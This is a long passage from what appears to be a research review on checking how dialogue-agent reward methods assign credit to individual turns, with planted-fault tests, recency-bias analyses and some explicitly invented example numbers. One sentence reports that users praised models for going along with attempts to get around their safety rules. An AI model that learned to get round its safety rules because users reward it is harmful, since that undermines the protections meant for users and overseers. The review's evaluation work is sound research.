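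Rewards inferred from user reactions are noisy. A user who answers a question earns the agent a +1 even if the question was unnecessary. A user may challenge an agent that was right to refuse a request, or change their mind for reasons unrelated to the agent. Closing the conversation overlaps with final success, which the agent is already rewarded for. Linking each reaction to the agent's latest actions is also an assumption, because the user may be reacting to something earlier.

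In the flight conversation, the customer would supply the booking, accept the flight and accept the low fee, then probably object when the agent raised the price in turn 4. The scores would be +1, +1, +1 and −1, so the turn that fixed the mistake would score lowest. Zhao and colleagues expect reactions to be most informative when users can observe the results of the agent's work. In their telecom tasks, for example, users change settings on their own phones and report what happened. When progress depends on a database or a company policy, the user often can't tell whether the agent acted correctly.

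Reactions also depend on the stage of the conversation. Most users answer an opening question, so a +1 at that point is weak evidence of the question's quality. FACA therefore compares each reaction with those at the same turn number in other attempts at the same task. A check of turn credit could make the same adjustment, but it would still have few bad reactions to use. In one training run, only 9% of the 154,219 recorded reactions counted as friction, while 76% counted as progress.

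With real users, someone has to identify the reactions first. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Two annotators agreed well on whether a message contained positive feedback, negative feedback or none (kappa 0.74). GPT-4o-mini did much worse when it labelled every message. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found just 36% of all the messages with feedback.

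Positive feedback was rare in these conversations, and negative feedback was common in later turns. In LMSYS, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, compared with 96% from the fifth message onwards. A method that gave less credit to later turns could therefore agree with negative feedback regardless of what was said. Liu and colleagues also found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing inadequate requests, including attempts to get around its safety rules, so agreement with that praise would be a reason to distrust the credit.

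Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such feedback is more useful than its reputation suggests. They asked language models to revise answers that real users had complained about, with or without showing them the complaint. A large model resolved the issue in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. The automatic check behind these figures agreed only weakly with a human annotator (kappa 0.24), so the exact rates are uncertain. The complaint also defined what counted as resolved, which favours the models that were shown it.

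Their results also matter for anyone who would rather ask a language model to judge the turns, because the judge often missed something the user had noticed. When only the revision made with the complaint fixed the issue, a strong model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model's answers and 54% of the time for the small model's.

A complaint doesn't always mean the turn was bad. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered the feedback for whether it would apply to everyone who asked the same question, only 47.9% passed. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been a good answer to the request as written. Complaints like this should be removed from a test of turn quality but kept in a test of momentary satisfaction.

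Researchers can also use the timing of reactions to check a redistribution method without training an agent. They first measure how well each turn's credit agrees with the reaction that immediately follows it, then repeat the calculation with the reaction one turn later. If the agreement is just as strong with the later reaction, the credit probably reflects the general mood of the conversation and not the individual turn. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar shift in a single-run training experiment. When they moved each reaction by one user message, the benefit of training on reactions disappeared.

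## Can the method find a good or bad turn that was planted?

A user's smile or complaint doesn't show how much credit a turn deserved, but researchers can avoid this by deciding the right answer in advance. In a *recovery test*, they assign each turn a value, compute the conversation-level labels from those values, and check whether a method trained only on the labels recovers the values. In a *sensitivity test*, they show a trained method two versions of a conversation that differ in one turn, and check whether the credit changes where it should.

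### Recovering values that are known in advance

A recovery test has six steps:

1. Write a rule that gives each turn a value based on its text and context. For example, finding the right flight could be worth 4 points, stating a wrong fee −1 and correcting a mistake 1.
2. Apply the rule to a large set of conversations in which each kind of turn occurs at many positions.
3. Add up the values $v_t$ in each conversation and add random noise $\varepsilon$ to get the label, $R=\sum_t v_t+\varepsilon$.
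4. Train the redistribution method on the texts and labels, and keep the values hidden.
5. On new conversations, compare the method's credit with the hidden values, one conversation at a time.
6. Repeat the test with more noise and with fewer conversations.

Under this rule, the four turns of the flight conversation are worth 0, 4, −1 and 1. They add up to 4, and with noise, the label might be 4.3.

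These conditions are easy because the label is a sum of turn values, as least-squares methods assume. A method that fails here is unlikely to do better with real customers. A harder version breaks that assumption, for instance by counting the worst turn twice. The researcher should then compare the credit the method gives each turn with the change in the expected label after that turn, which a simulation can estimate.

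A recovery test could also help explain why RRD gave such flat rewards in the video calls. If the known values differ widely within each conversation and RRD still gives the turns nearly equal credit, the method is causing the flatness. If RRD recovers the values, the likelier cause is that the real ratings were too few or too uninformative.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, ran a true recovery test of reward credit, though in simulated control tasks and not in dialogue. In one task, an agent moves around a square for 100 steps. It earns a point for every step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already passed through another zone to collect a key. The models saw the agent's positions and were trained on the total score of each attempt. Early and colleagues then measured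 the error on the hidden step rewards:

| Model | Squared error of the total | Squared error of the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each step without its history | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Takes differences between successive predictions | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Reads the history and adds up step rewards | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Same, with the current step as a direct extra input | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The model that takes differences between predictions, as RUDDER does, had the lowest error on the total reward. But it predicted the step rewards about as badly as the model that couldn't know whether the agent had the key, although its results varied a lot between runs. Early and colleagues suggest it predicted step rewards badly because training corrected only the prediction for the complete attempt, so nothing kept the intermediate predictions accurate.

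Even a perfect version of RUDDER could score badly on this task. RUDDER would give credit for collecting the key because that step raises the expected total, but the fixed reward arrives only in the treasure zone. The same mismatch would occur in the flight conversation if the question about the booking made success more likely but the researcher had given it a value of 0. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to compare the method's output with the fixed values directly or convert those values into contributions first.

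Early and colleagues also tested noisy labels by swapping the totals of different attempts. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before their best model did as badly as the model without history did on clean labels. Random swaps are less harmful than human bias, though, because a customer who gives the ending extra weight distorts every label in the same direction, and a method that fits those labels well will give the last turn too much reward. Early and colleagues also note that people give far fewer labels and find comparisons easier than exact scores, but they didn't test either difference. Their models learned from several thousand attempts per task, while the reward models for video calls had 500 conversations in unrestricted language.

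### Changing one turn

A sensitivity test uses the trained method as it is:

1. Choose conversations without serious faults that the method hasn't trained on.
2. Write a faulty version of one agent turn, and a harmless rewrite of the same turn.
3. Decide how the conversation continues after the change.
4. Collect a new conversation-level label for every version, in the same way as for the originals.
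5. Run the method on all versions and compare the credit turn by turn.

The same kind of fault should appear at every position, so it has to be one that can occur in any turn, such as ignoring half of the customer's message. A wrong fee makes little sense in turn 1, before the agent has found a flight. Using each conversation several times, with the fault in a different turn each time, also keeps the topic and the customer the same across positions.

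The harmless rewrite controls for changes in style and length. If a language model writes the faulty turns and a person wrote the rest, the method may respond to the change in style. A faulty turn that is twice as long may also gain or lose credit because of its length alone. The same writer should therefore produce both rewrites, at about the same length. A fault counts as detected only if it changes the credit more than the harmless rewrite does.

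Before the test, readers who don't know which turn was altered should name the worst turn and mark anything later in the conversation that no longer makes sense. If the original already contained a worse turn, the method shouldn't give the planted one the lowest credit. Faults that the readers miss should stay in the test as a separate group, because they may still be real, like the low fee in the flight conversation.

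Crude faults, such as insults or nonsense, are easy to write and easy to detect. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) creates subtler ones in pairs of conversations used to train a reward model that scores whole conversations. Both conversations in a pair start with the same opening, taken from an existing conversation, and the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro then plays both the user and the assistant for up to five turns. In the better conversation, the assistant simply answers the user. In the worse one, it first turns the user's message into a related but different request, then writes a good answer to that request. The transcript keeps the user's original message, so the reply is fluent but misses the point. For example, a customer who asks how to change the date of a flight might get clear instructions for changing the seat.

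*MUSIC* doesn't test turn credit. Every generated reply in the worse conversation follows the recipe for faulty replies, so there is no single bad turn to find, and the two simulated users soon say different things. Li and colleagues report no human check of the faults. They tested the reward model by letting it choose replies in new conversations, which Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged. A researcher could adapt the recipe by applying it to only one turn. But a method trained on *MUSIC* pairs would need to be tested on a different kind of fault, because its training already included this one.

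Researchers can plant good turns in the same way, preferably in mediocre conversations, which leave room for improvement. They might replace a vague answer with a precise one and check whether the turn's credit rises. They should keep results for good and bad turns separate because normalised implicit rewards and the credits in *Sotopia-RL* can't go below zero, which limits how far a bad turn can lower them.

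### What happens after the fault

A thorough test includes conversations where the fault has no effect on later turns, where it makes them worse, and where a later turn repairs it. The customer in the flight conversation gave a 4 after the fault in turn 3 was corrected, but would have given a 1 after the same fault if they had first seen the true price on the bill.

Whether turn 3 should also get the same credit in both versions depends on what the credit is meant to measure. The turn's quality is the same in both, and so is the expected label just after it. A method that reads the conversation only up to the turn being scored will give turn 3 the same raw credit in both versions, because the text up to that point is identical. A language model that divides the label after reading the whole conversation may assign turn 3 more of the blame when the customer ends up with an unexpected bill.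 That is reasonable if the aim is to explain the final outcome, but it isn't a better measure of how good the message was.

New labels are necessary because an old one can force the method to make a mistake. Suppose the conversation was labeled 5 when it had the correct fee, and the researcher plants the wrong fee in turn 3 but keeps the 5. A method that has to divide the full label among the turns can then take credit away from turn 3 only by giving it to other turns.

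A new label may also differ from the old one by chance, since people and simulated customers don't always respond the same way. Research on tool-using agents has a control for this. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the benchmark *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each changed action with a placebo, in which the agent resumes from the same point with its original action. To apply this control to dialogue, the researcher would continue the conversation from the original turn as often as from the faulty one.

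In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) plant faults in the work of language-model agents that cooperate on coding, mathematics and research tasks. They take a successful run, have the language model DeepSeek-R1 corrupt the action at a random step, and let the agents continue from there. If the task now fails, they record the corrupted step as the cause. Otherwise, they try another step.

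This filter keeps only faults that led to failure, so the planted examples don't include any mistake that the agents managed to repair. It can also record the wrong cause, because the published procedure doesn't include a placebo run. Suppose half of the corruptions are harmless and the other half always cause failure. If a rerun fails by chance 20% of the time, then out of every 100 corruptions, 50 cause a failure and 10 are harmless but still end in failure, so one in six of the recorded causes would be wrong.

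*AgenTracer* tests error localisation, not reward credit. Its model names one decisive step, the earliest whose correction would have turned failure into success, and does not score the other steps. A redistribution method could be tested the same way by treating its lowest-credit step as its answer. Who&When Pro, a later collection described in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, also plants errors in successful runs, and replays the steps before each error so that the run is the same up to that point. *ReplayRCA* rewards a diagnosis if the proposed change makes the failed run succeed, but notes that such a change need not target the earliest cause.

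*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) comes closer to turn credit because it estimates the size of a step's effect. It has the agent redo its choice at one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. The method passed a check against synthetic cases with known causes, but it estimates effects from reruns instead of inferring rewards from a label.

A fault may also cause harm through intermediate turns, as when an agent misreads a date, searches for flights on the wrong day and then books one. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) studies a related problem: finding the earlier turns that supplied the information in a later message. Its test conversations have no planted sources, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no certain record of the sources exists. Language models drew the reference graphs, and three of the paper's authors judged 95% of a sample of 100 from the first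 annotation round to be correct or have only minor issues.

The source of an error isn't always to blame for it, either. In one example from *Tokengeist*, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then says to cancel only the hotel. The agent cancels the flight anyway. *Tokengeist* aims to trace this error back to the user's first request, but that request was reasonable when the user made it, so turn credit should fall on the agent's failure to follow the correction.

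Still, the results suggest that a test of planted faults in long conversations should also vary both the distance between the fault and the ending and the number of turns that pass the error on. On one of two test sets, a simple method that looks back only once found 65% of sources that fed directly into the message from up to four turns earlier, and 32% of those from ten or more turns earlier. When the information had passed through one or two intermediate turns, the method found only 30% of sources within four turns.

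### Measuring the response

The simplest measure is how often the planted bad turn gets the lowest credit in its conversation. If the planted turn is one of k turns tied for lowest, it can count as 1/k of a hit.

This measure ignores how far the credit fell. Let $c_t$ be the credit of turn $t$ in the clean version and $c'_t$ its credit in the version with a fault at turn $k$. The drop at the planted turn, compared with the average drop elsewhere, is

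$$D=(c_k-c'_k)-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t\neq k}(c_t-c'_t)$$

The subtraction matters because the label usually falls too. In the flight conversation, the correct fee gives a label of 5 and the wrong one a label of 4:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, correct fee | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Equal shares, wrong fee | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Follows the content, correct fee | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
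| Follows the content, wrong fee | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

With equal shares, every turn loses 0.25 points, so $D$ is 0, although the loss at turn 3 alone could look like a response to the fault. When credit follows the content, turn 3 loses 1.5 points while the others gain 0.17 on average, so $D$ is 1.67. As with the face measure, comparing methods requires dividing $D$ by the standard deviation of the credits.

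*Spill-over* is the average size of the change in credit, up or down, for turns that the researcher didn't edit. It should be close to zero for turns before the fault. This is guaranteed for a method that scores each turn using only the conversation so far, because those turns and everything before them are unchanged. The measure is more informative for methods that use the final label or read the whole conversation. Changes after the fault need more careful interpretation because some are legitimate. In the last row, for example, turn 4 gains half a point because it now corrects a mistake.

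### Two hundred invented dialogues

The following numbers are invented. A researcher takes 50 clean four-turn dialogues and makes four copies of each, with a fault in a different turn of each copy. That gives 200 dialogues, 50 for each position. The table compares how often the planted turn gets the lowest credit with how often the same turn already had the lowest credit in the clean version:

| Position of the fault | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | All |
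|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest credit with the fault | 20 of 50 (40%) | 22 of 50 (44%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 44 of 50 (88%) | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Lowest credit without the fault | 2 of 50 (4%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 13 of 50 (26%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

The overall rate of 58% is well above the 25% expected by chance, but it varies by position, from 40% for faults in the first turn to 88% for faults in the last. With 50 dialogues per position, the margins of error are about 14 and 9 points respectively, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance. An agent trained on this credit would often get no clear signal about a bad first turn.

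The overall rate also depends on where the researcher puts the faults. If 140 of the 200 faults were in turn 4 and 20 in each of the other turns, the same method would find about 152 of them, or 76%. Putting 50 faults in each turn prevents this and also keeps rules that use only a turn's position at chance. A rule that always gives turn 4 the lowest credit would find only the 50 faults there, or 25%.

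The rise may be partly because the method tends to give low credit to the end of a dialogue. It already gave turn 4 the lowest credit in 60% of the clean dialogues. Compared with the clean versions, the success rate increased by 36 points for turn 1 and 28 points for turn 4, so by this measure the method did better on turn 1. But this comparison favors turn 1, because turn 4 had less room to improve.

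The average drop $D$ at each position can help distinguish these explanations. If $D$ is about the same at every position, the method is equally sensitive to early and late faults, and late turns reach the bottom more often because they start closer to it. If $D$ is much larger in turn 4, the method is more sensitive to late faults. Moving an unchanged turn to another position tests the effect of position more directly.

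### Planted faults and natural ones

The main weakness of both designs is that a method that finds artificial faults may not find natural ones. A planted fault is usually the only one in an otherwise good conversation, while a natural failure may build up over several slightly unhelpful replies, none clearly the worst. Natural failures are also more likely when the customer's request is difficult or unclear. A method could also learn to recognise how a language model writes deliberate mistakes, especially if the method's training data contain similar ones.

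*AgenTracer* offers a limited comparison between planted and natural failures. Its model was trained on a mixture of both. Without seeing the correct answer to the task, the model named the right step in 19% of coding runs, 58% of mathematics runs and 36% of general agent runs that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training. On two sets of agent failures labelled by people, it scored 21% and 37%. These scores fall within the range of the first three, but the tasks differ, and the runs kept out of training also mix planted and natural failures. Separate scores for the two kinds would give a much clearer answer without any new labels.

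The natural failures in that mixture are labeled by correcting errors instead of planting them. A language model with access to the correct answer goes through a failed run from the beginning and proposes a small correction at each step. The first correction that makes the run succeed marks the decisive error. For dialogue, a researcher could similarly repair one turn of a conversation that went badly, continue it, and check whether the repaired turn gains credit. Only the repair would then be artificial. It must not reveal information that the agent couldn't have had, though, or an early turn may look decisive simply because it was the first chance to pass on the answer.

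Even with such repairs, the test covers only faults that someone knew how to fix. A method that finds 80% of planted faults but only 40% of the natural ones identified by readers may have learned to recognize edited conversations. The 40% figure is more relevant for an agent that will learn from real conversations.

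## Does the credit follow what a turn says or where it stands?

A redistribution method may give late turns more credit than early ones for three reasons. Late turns may matter more, as when an agent confirms a booking in its last message. The person who rated the conversation may have let the ending dominate the score. Or the method may favour late turns regardless of what they contain. Only the last is a fault in the method, but all three can produce the same pattern of credit.

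*Recency bias* means giving late turns more credit than their content or effect warrants. No published study appears to have measured it in redistributed dialogue rewards. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people rating chatbots, reward models scoring single answers, and step-by-step mathematics.

### When late turns deserve the credit

An agent usually has to ask questions before it can act, so the turns that settle the outcome tend to come late. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) gives an example in which a tourist talks to an agent at an information centre. The learned reward is highest for turn 3, where the agent completes the transaction, and next highest for turn 2, where it gathers the details. The polite closing turn gets roughly a tenth as much. These rewards could well reflect what each turn contributed, but one example can't show how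 the method treats endings in general.

Mistakes can cluster late too. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), failed solutions to mathematics problems often contain many correct steps before the first decisive error. *VisualPRM* (2025) reports that, on problems with images, the error rate is low in the first three steps and then rises with the step number. The paper attributes this rise to harder problems taking more steps, which means the late steps come mostly from hard problems.

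Only long conversations have a turn 12, and many of them may be long because something went wrong. In a chart of average credit by turn number, the averages for late turns therefore come from a different mix of conversations than the averages for early turns. Researchers can avoid this by comparing turns within a conversation or by grouping conversations of similar length.

### How heavily people weigh the ending

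In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another trial, the same people endured that minute plus 30 seconds in which the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it contained more pain. Psychologists summarise such results as the *peak-end rule*, which is that people judge an experience roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one.

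Suppose a customer's satisfaction goes up and down over four turns. If the final rating is the average of all four turns, one extra point at any turn adds 0.25. If it is the average of the best turn and the last turn, an extra point at the last turn adds at least 0.5, and an extra point at an earlier turn adds nothing if that turn still scores below the best one.

A method that fits such ratings well should give the last turn more credit, because that turn did more to raise the rating. The credit then accurately reflects the rating, so any objection is to the rating rather than the method. An agent trained on this credit may learn to end conversations pleasantly and neglect the middle.

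In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers exchanged six messages a side with one of four chatbots. They marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, and at the end they rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Smith and colleagues then used the six turn ratings to predict the final one. Later turns generally got larger weights, which they interpreted as a "possible recency bias".

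The weights have other possible explanations. Every conversation opened with "Hi!", so the first replies were mostly pleasantries. A rater can learn little about a chatbot from these, so a low weight may be reasonable. The same worker also gave both kinds of rating, so the mark for the sixth reply may already reflect their view of the whole conversation. Smith and colleagues suggest that impressions may accumulate as the conversation goes on. The six separate weights are also rough estimates, because there were about 68 conversations per chatbot on average.

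A better design would take the turn ratings from outside readers and the final rating from the user. Researchers could also vary when users give the final rating, asking half of them immediately and the other half a day later. Smith and colleagues review psychology research which predicts that people give extra weight to the beginning and end of an experience, and that the end weighs most when they judge immediately. If late turns weigh less in the delayed ratings, part of their weight in the immediate ratings came from memory, since both groups had the same kind of conversations.

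### How prediction differences create a tilt

Methods like RUDDER credit a turn with the change in the predicted final label. If the predictor gets little information about the label before the last turn, that turn gets most of the credit.

Suppose booking conversations score 2 on average, so a sensible prediction before turn 1 of the flight conversation is 2. A perfect predictor would then predict 2, 4, 3 and 4 after the four turns. A slow predictor also starts at 2, but until the conversation is over it moves only a tenth of the way from the average to the perfect prediction. It predicts 2.0, 2.2, 2.1 and 4.0.

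| Credit | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Slow predictor | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Slow predictor, starting from zero | 2.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 4 |

To see where the 1.9 comes from, let $v_t$ be the true expected label after turn $t$, $\mu$ the average label, and $\lambda_t$ the fraction of the distance from $\mu$ to $v_t$ that the prediction covers. The prediction is $g_t=\mu+\lambda_t(v_t-\mu)$, and the credit is

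$$r_t=g_t-g_{t-1}=\lambda_t(v_t-v_{t-1})+(\lambda_t-\lambda_{t-1})(v_{t-1}-\mu)$$

The first term is the turn's own contribution, multiplied by $\lambda_t$. The second is credit for progress in earlier turns that the predictor missed at the time. At turn 4, $\lambda$ jumps from 0.1 to 1, so the turn gets 1 for its own contribution and 0.9 for progress the agent had already made.

The late credit can also be negative. If turn 1 ruins a conversation and the expected label drops from 2 to 1 and stays there, the slow predictor gives turn 1 a credit of −0.1 and the last turn −0.9, although the last turn did no harm. Over all conversations, the undeserved positive and negative credit cancels out, so the average credit at every position can be zero even when the method puts nearly all of its credit on the last turn. A chart therefore has to show the average absolute credit, or separate conversations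 that scored above average from those that scored below.

The bottom row of the table has a different fault. The RUDDER formula given earlier starts from zero, so it credits turn 1 with the average score of all booking conversations, whatever that turn contains. This bias towards the start does show up in average credit. Starting from the average label removes it. *AgentOPSD* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, similarly starts from the average reward. If the credits must still add up to 4, sharing the starting 2 equally among the turns gives 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 2.4 and leaves their ranking unchanged.

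*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) divides a response's score among its tokens and sets the score of an empty response to zero. That zero is arbitrary for reward models that learn from comparisons, because training constrains only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score the model outputs would leave the training loss the same but give the first token 10 more points of credit.

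### Whether predictors are really slow

The main experiment in Nikulkov's paper measures something close to $\lambda$. He trained reward models on pairs of responses and tested how often they scored the better response higher, once from the complete responses and once from only the first half of each. The ranges cover seven underlying language models:

| Training | Correct at the end | Correct halfway |
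|---|---|---|
| Final score only (the usual way) | 84–94% | 48–60% |
| Implicit process rewards | 78–84% | 74–80% |
| Final score plus two consistency penalties | 84–94% | 58–89% |

Given only the first half of a response, most of the usual models were little more accurate than chance. Other models trained on the same preferences did better, so the first half did contain evidence, and the late jump in accuracy came largely from the training rather than the responses. These were single answers cut in half by length, and the outcome of a conversation might become clear later. But the same comparison can help show whether a model is slow to predict the outcome or the evidence for it appears late.

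Implicit process rewards lost only four or five points halfway, which suggests that methods like ITPO are less exposed to this problem. These rewards were also less accurate at the end.

The usual models didn't quite fit the derivation's assumption of slowness, though, because their scores jumped from token to token instead of staying near the average. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives two examples in which a model trained on outcomes also produced volatile scores that poorly matched the correctness of the steps. A method can therefore pass every test for recency bias and still assign credit badly. If the predictions for the flight conversation ran 2, 3.5, 1, 3 and 4, the credits would be 1.5, −2.5, 2 and 1. These credits don't consistently favor later turns, but the −2.5 would teach the agent to avoid finding the right flight.

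Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties. One grows with the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other with the gap between neighbouring scores. In his example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 belongs. The corrected reward model's score falls sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers afterwards. But penalising every jump also discourages jumps that are deserved, and Nikulkov describes a trade-off between accuracy and smoothness. The remedy can also leave much of the problem unsolved, as a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved only from 52% to 58% at the halfway point.

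Some methods deliberately make credit depend on position. *P2S* (2026) combines the rewards for single reasoning steps into one score and gives later steps more weight, to allow the model a "grace period" for exploration and early missteps. This makes sense if early errors are easy to correct. In a conversation, an early misunderstanding may waste several of the user's turns, and the same weighting would understate that harm.

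### Low scores on the final step

The best-known measurement of credit by position comes from process reward models, which score every step of a solution. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, generated eight solutions per problem and checked which step received the lowest score from each of several published models. For four of the models, the final step scored lowest in more than 40% of solutions. If scores were random, the final step of a ten-step solution would score lowest 10% of the time. Two of the four, both called EurusPRM, use implicit process rewards, so they learned from labels for whole answers.

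The final step usually states the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers tune these models to pick the best of several solutions, a test that checks only the answer, and that the models have shifted from scoring the reasoning to scoring the result. The two models they trained themselves give the final step their lowest score much less often.

However, a low final score isn't always a mistake. Math-Shepherd, another of the four models, was trained to estimate the chance that a solution will still reach the right answer. In a failed solution, this chance ends at zero, so even a perfect estimate is lowest at the final step. An earlier step may still deserve most of the blame. If the estimates after four steps are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last is the lowest, but the largest drop is at step 2, which would get most of the blame if credit were based on the differences between successive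 estimates. Interpreting the 40% also requires knowing how many of the solutions failed.

Solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step give clearer evidence, because a model that judges only the answer has no basis for marking them down. The four models located the error in an average of 14% to 28% of these solutions, compared with 54% and 58% for the two models from Zhang and colleagues. Several other published models scored below 14%, so attention to the final answer may not fully explain the low scores.

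The same check works in dialogue, using conversations that ended well despite a bad turn. In the flight conversation, a method that assigns credit based on the outcome will tend to miss the wrong fee in turn 3. If a method finds bad turns in failed conversations but misses similar ones in successful conversations, its credit depends too much on how the conversation ended.

Nobody appears to have repeated the final-step count on newer models. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* examines a different fault, high scores for steps that are plausible but wrong. A model could stop favoring the last step and still have this fault.

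### Comparing credit with position and ratings

A researcher can first test how much of the variation in credit a turn's position explains by predicting each turn's credit from its position alone, in conversations of similar length. The researcher then does the same for the held-out human ratings. If position explains most of the variation in credit but little of the variation in ratings, the method is probably assigning credit based on position. If it explains much of both, the better turns may tend to come at similar points in each conversation.

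A regression can include position and rating together:

$$r_{it}=a_i+b\,p_{it}+c\,q_{it}+d\,p_{it}(R_i-\bar R)+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $r_{it}$ is the credit of turn $t$ in conversation $i$, $p_{it}$ is its position from 0 for the first turn to 1 for the last, and $q_{it}$ is its human rating. $R_i-\bar R$ is the gap between the conversation's label and the average label, and $a_i$ accounts for the overall level of credit in each conversation. In a conversation with an average label, $b$ is the extra credit that the last turn gets over an equally rated first turn. If $d$ is positive, late turns get more positive credit in good conversations and more negative credit in bad ones, which is the pattern a slow predictor would produce.

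The flight conversation is far too small for a real regression, but it illustrates the method. If we leave out the last term and use the readers' ratings of 3, 5, 1 and 4, we get $b=1.7$ and $c=0.3$ from the slow predictor's credits, and $b=0.2$ and $c=0.7$ from the perfect predictor's.

A positive $b$ doesn't prove bias. If the ratings measure turn quality, late turns may deserve extra credit for their contribution, which the ratings leave out. Noise in the ratings can also make $b$ positive, because when late turns are truly better but the ratings capture this only partly, the regression attributes the rest to position. Using more readers per turn reduces this second error, and asking them to rate contribution addresses the first problem.

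### Moving a turn

An experiment can separate content from position more directly. The researcher picks a message that makes sense in several places, such as a note that the fare includes one checked bag, and inserts the same words early in some copies of a conversation and late in others. Readers confirm that the message fits and is equally useful in both places. If the message gets more credit when it appears late, the method's credit depends partly on position.

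A turn in the last slot may also receive delayed credit for earlier turns. To correct for this, the researcher puts an empty remark of about the same length in the same slots and subtracts its credit from the useful message's credit. If the difference is small in early slots and large in the last one, the method is less sensitive to early turns. Planting faults at different positions tests the same sensitivity, but it changes the wording as well as the position.

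*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar experiment on reward models, using multiple-choice questions. Moving the correct answer between options A and D changed the results by 2% to 28%, depending on the model. One older model strongly favoured the last option, while the strongest models each favoured at least one option. Position can affect a reward model's output even when the content stays the same, and the bias isn't always towards the end. ITPO's high reward for turn 1 in a tutoring conversation is another reason to test both ends of a conversation.

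A student project from a Stanford course contains a natural version of the experiment. *Hybrid Advantage Shaping with Goal-Aware Attention for Per-Turn Credit Assignment* (Li, Rodriguez and Leventis) trains a small model, TurnRD, to divide the final result among the turns of an agent that does household tasks in a text game. TurnRD reads the whole attempt and estimates a value for each turn. The method limits these values to between −2 and 2, then shifts them all by the same amount so that they add up to the result.

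The project report lists credits for three tasks but no averages by position. In one failed attempt, opening a drawer earned 1.033 at both turn 15 and turn 18. In another, it earned 1.106 at turns 26, 29 and 32. These matches suggest that credit follows the action regardless of its position, but they may instead come from the limit, which gives all values above 2 the same credit. In a successful attempt, two different actions, picking up a pillow and switching on a lamp, also both earned 0.883. A version of TurnRD that also receives the goal gave opening a drawer 0.956 at turn 30 and 1.205 at turn 33.

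Credit that ignores position can still be wrong. At least two of the drawers were empty, and both attempts failed. TurnRD is a course project with few examples, so it can illustrate the test but provides little evidence about learned credit in general.

Li and colleagues also standardise the credits before training. For each turn number, they subtract the average credit over eight attempts at the same task and divide by the spread. This stops a general tilt towards early or late turns from affecting the agent's training. But standardising adds no information, and if early credits are small and mostly noise, dividing them by their small spread turns the noise into full-sized rewards.

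### Adding a goodbye or cutting the ending

Another test adds a harmless exchange to the end of a conversation. In the flight conversation, the customer says thanks after turn 4 and the agent wishes them a good trip. The new turn should get almost no credit, and turn 4 should keep what it had. If the slow predictor now gives 2.2 after turn 4 and reaches 4.0 only after the goodbye, turn 4's credit falls from 1.9 to 0.1 and the goodbye gets 1.8, which means turn 4 originally got its credit for coming last rather than for the confirmation.

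People should also rate the longer version, because a friendly goodbye might improve the rating. If it does, the method is right to give the goodbye some credit. Splitting the label equally among the turns would also fail this test, because the goodbye would get a fifth of it, but every other turn would get the same share, so the failure wouldn't be due to recency bias.

The test can also catch turns that are blamed only because earlier evidence fades. *AgentOPSD* adds up evidence for success turn by turn and has a decay setting that can give recent turns more weight. Suppose the estimated support for success starts at 50% and one strong turn raises it to 88%. If the decay setting halves old evidence at each turn, a neutral goodbye lowers the support to 73%. If credit is the change in support, the goodbye gets negative credit even though it added no evidence either way. The paper includes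 decay so that evidence from many turns ago does not fix the estimate permanently, and researchers would have to weigh this benefit against the false blame.

A researcher can also test a method that reads the whole conversation by removing the last exchange, collecting a new label and running the method again. If the turn that now comes last gets a much larger share of the credit than before, although readers judge its contribution the same, the method favours the last position.

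If a method reads only up to each turn, cutting a conversation short doesn't change the raw credit of the turns that are kept, so the researcher has to test the method's predictions instead. At each cut, the method and readers who have seen the same text both predict the final label of the full conversation. If the readers predict much better, the method is missing early evidence. If neither can predict the label, the outcome may depend on what comes later.

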